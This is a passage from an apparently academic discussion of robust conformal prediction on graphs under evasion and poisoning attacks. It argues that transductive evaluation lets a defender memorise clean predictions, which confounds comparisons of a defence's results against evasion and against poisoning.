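An attack on the test examples breaks this condition. Robust versions of the method restore the guarantee by making the sets larger, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski try to keep the increase small. They assume an evasion attack, which alters the test inputs but leaves the calibration data clean. Graphs are only one possible application of their method.

On a graph, exchangeability is easiest to justify in the transductive setting. If a developer randomly splits the unlabelled nodes of one fixed graph into calibration and test nodes, both groups were used in the same way during training. Nodes that arrive later may differ systematically from the old ones, and their links can also alter the scores of the calibration nodes. This could be a good statistical reason to stay with the transductive setting, but the memorisation argument would still apply. A defender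 with the clean graph could store each test node's original prediction set, which would keep the guarantee under any attack without making the sets larger.

Researchers had not settled on one way of testing by 2026, when Ngo and colleagues still trained transductively in their benchmark. The memorisation objection applies to their evasion results, especially for defended models, but not to their poisoning results. If a defence does much better against evasion than against poisoning, readers can't tell from those two numbers whether it resists false links or benefits from having trained on the clean graph. A test with new nodes could help show which explanation is right.
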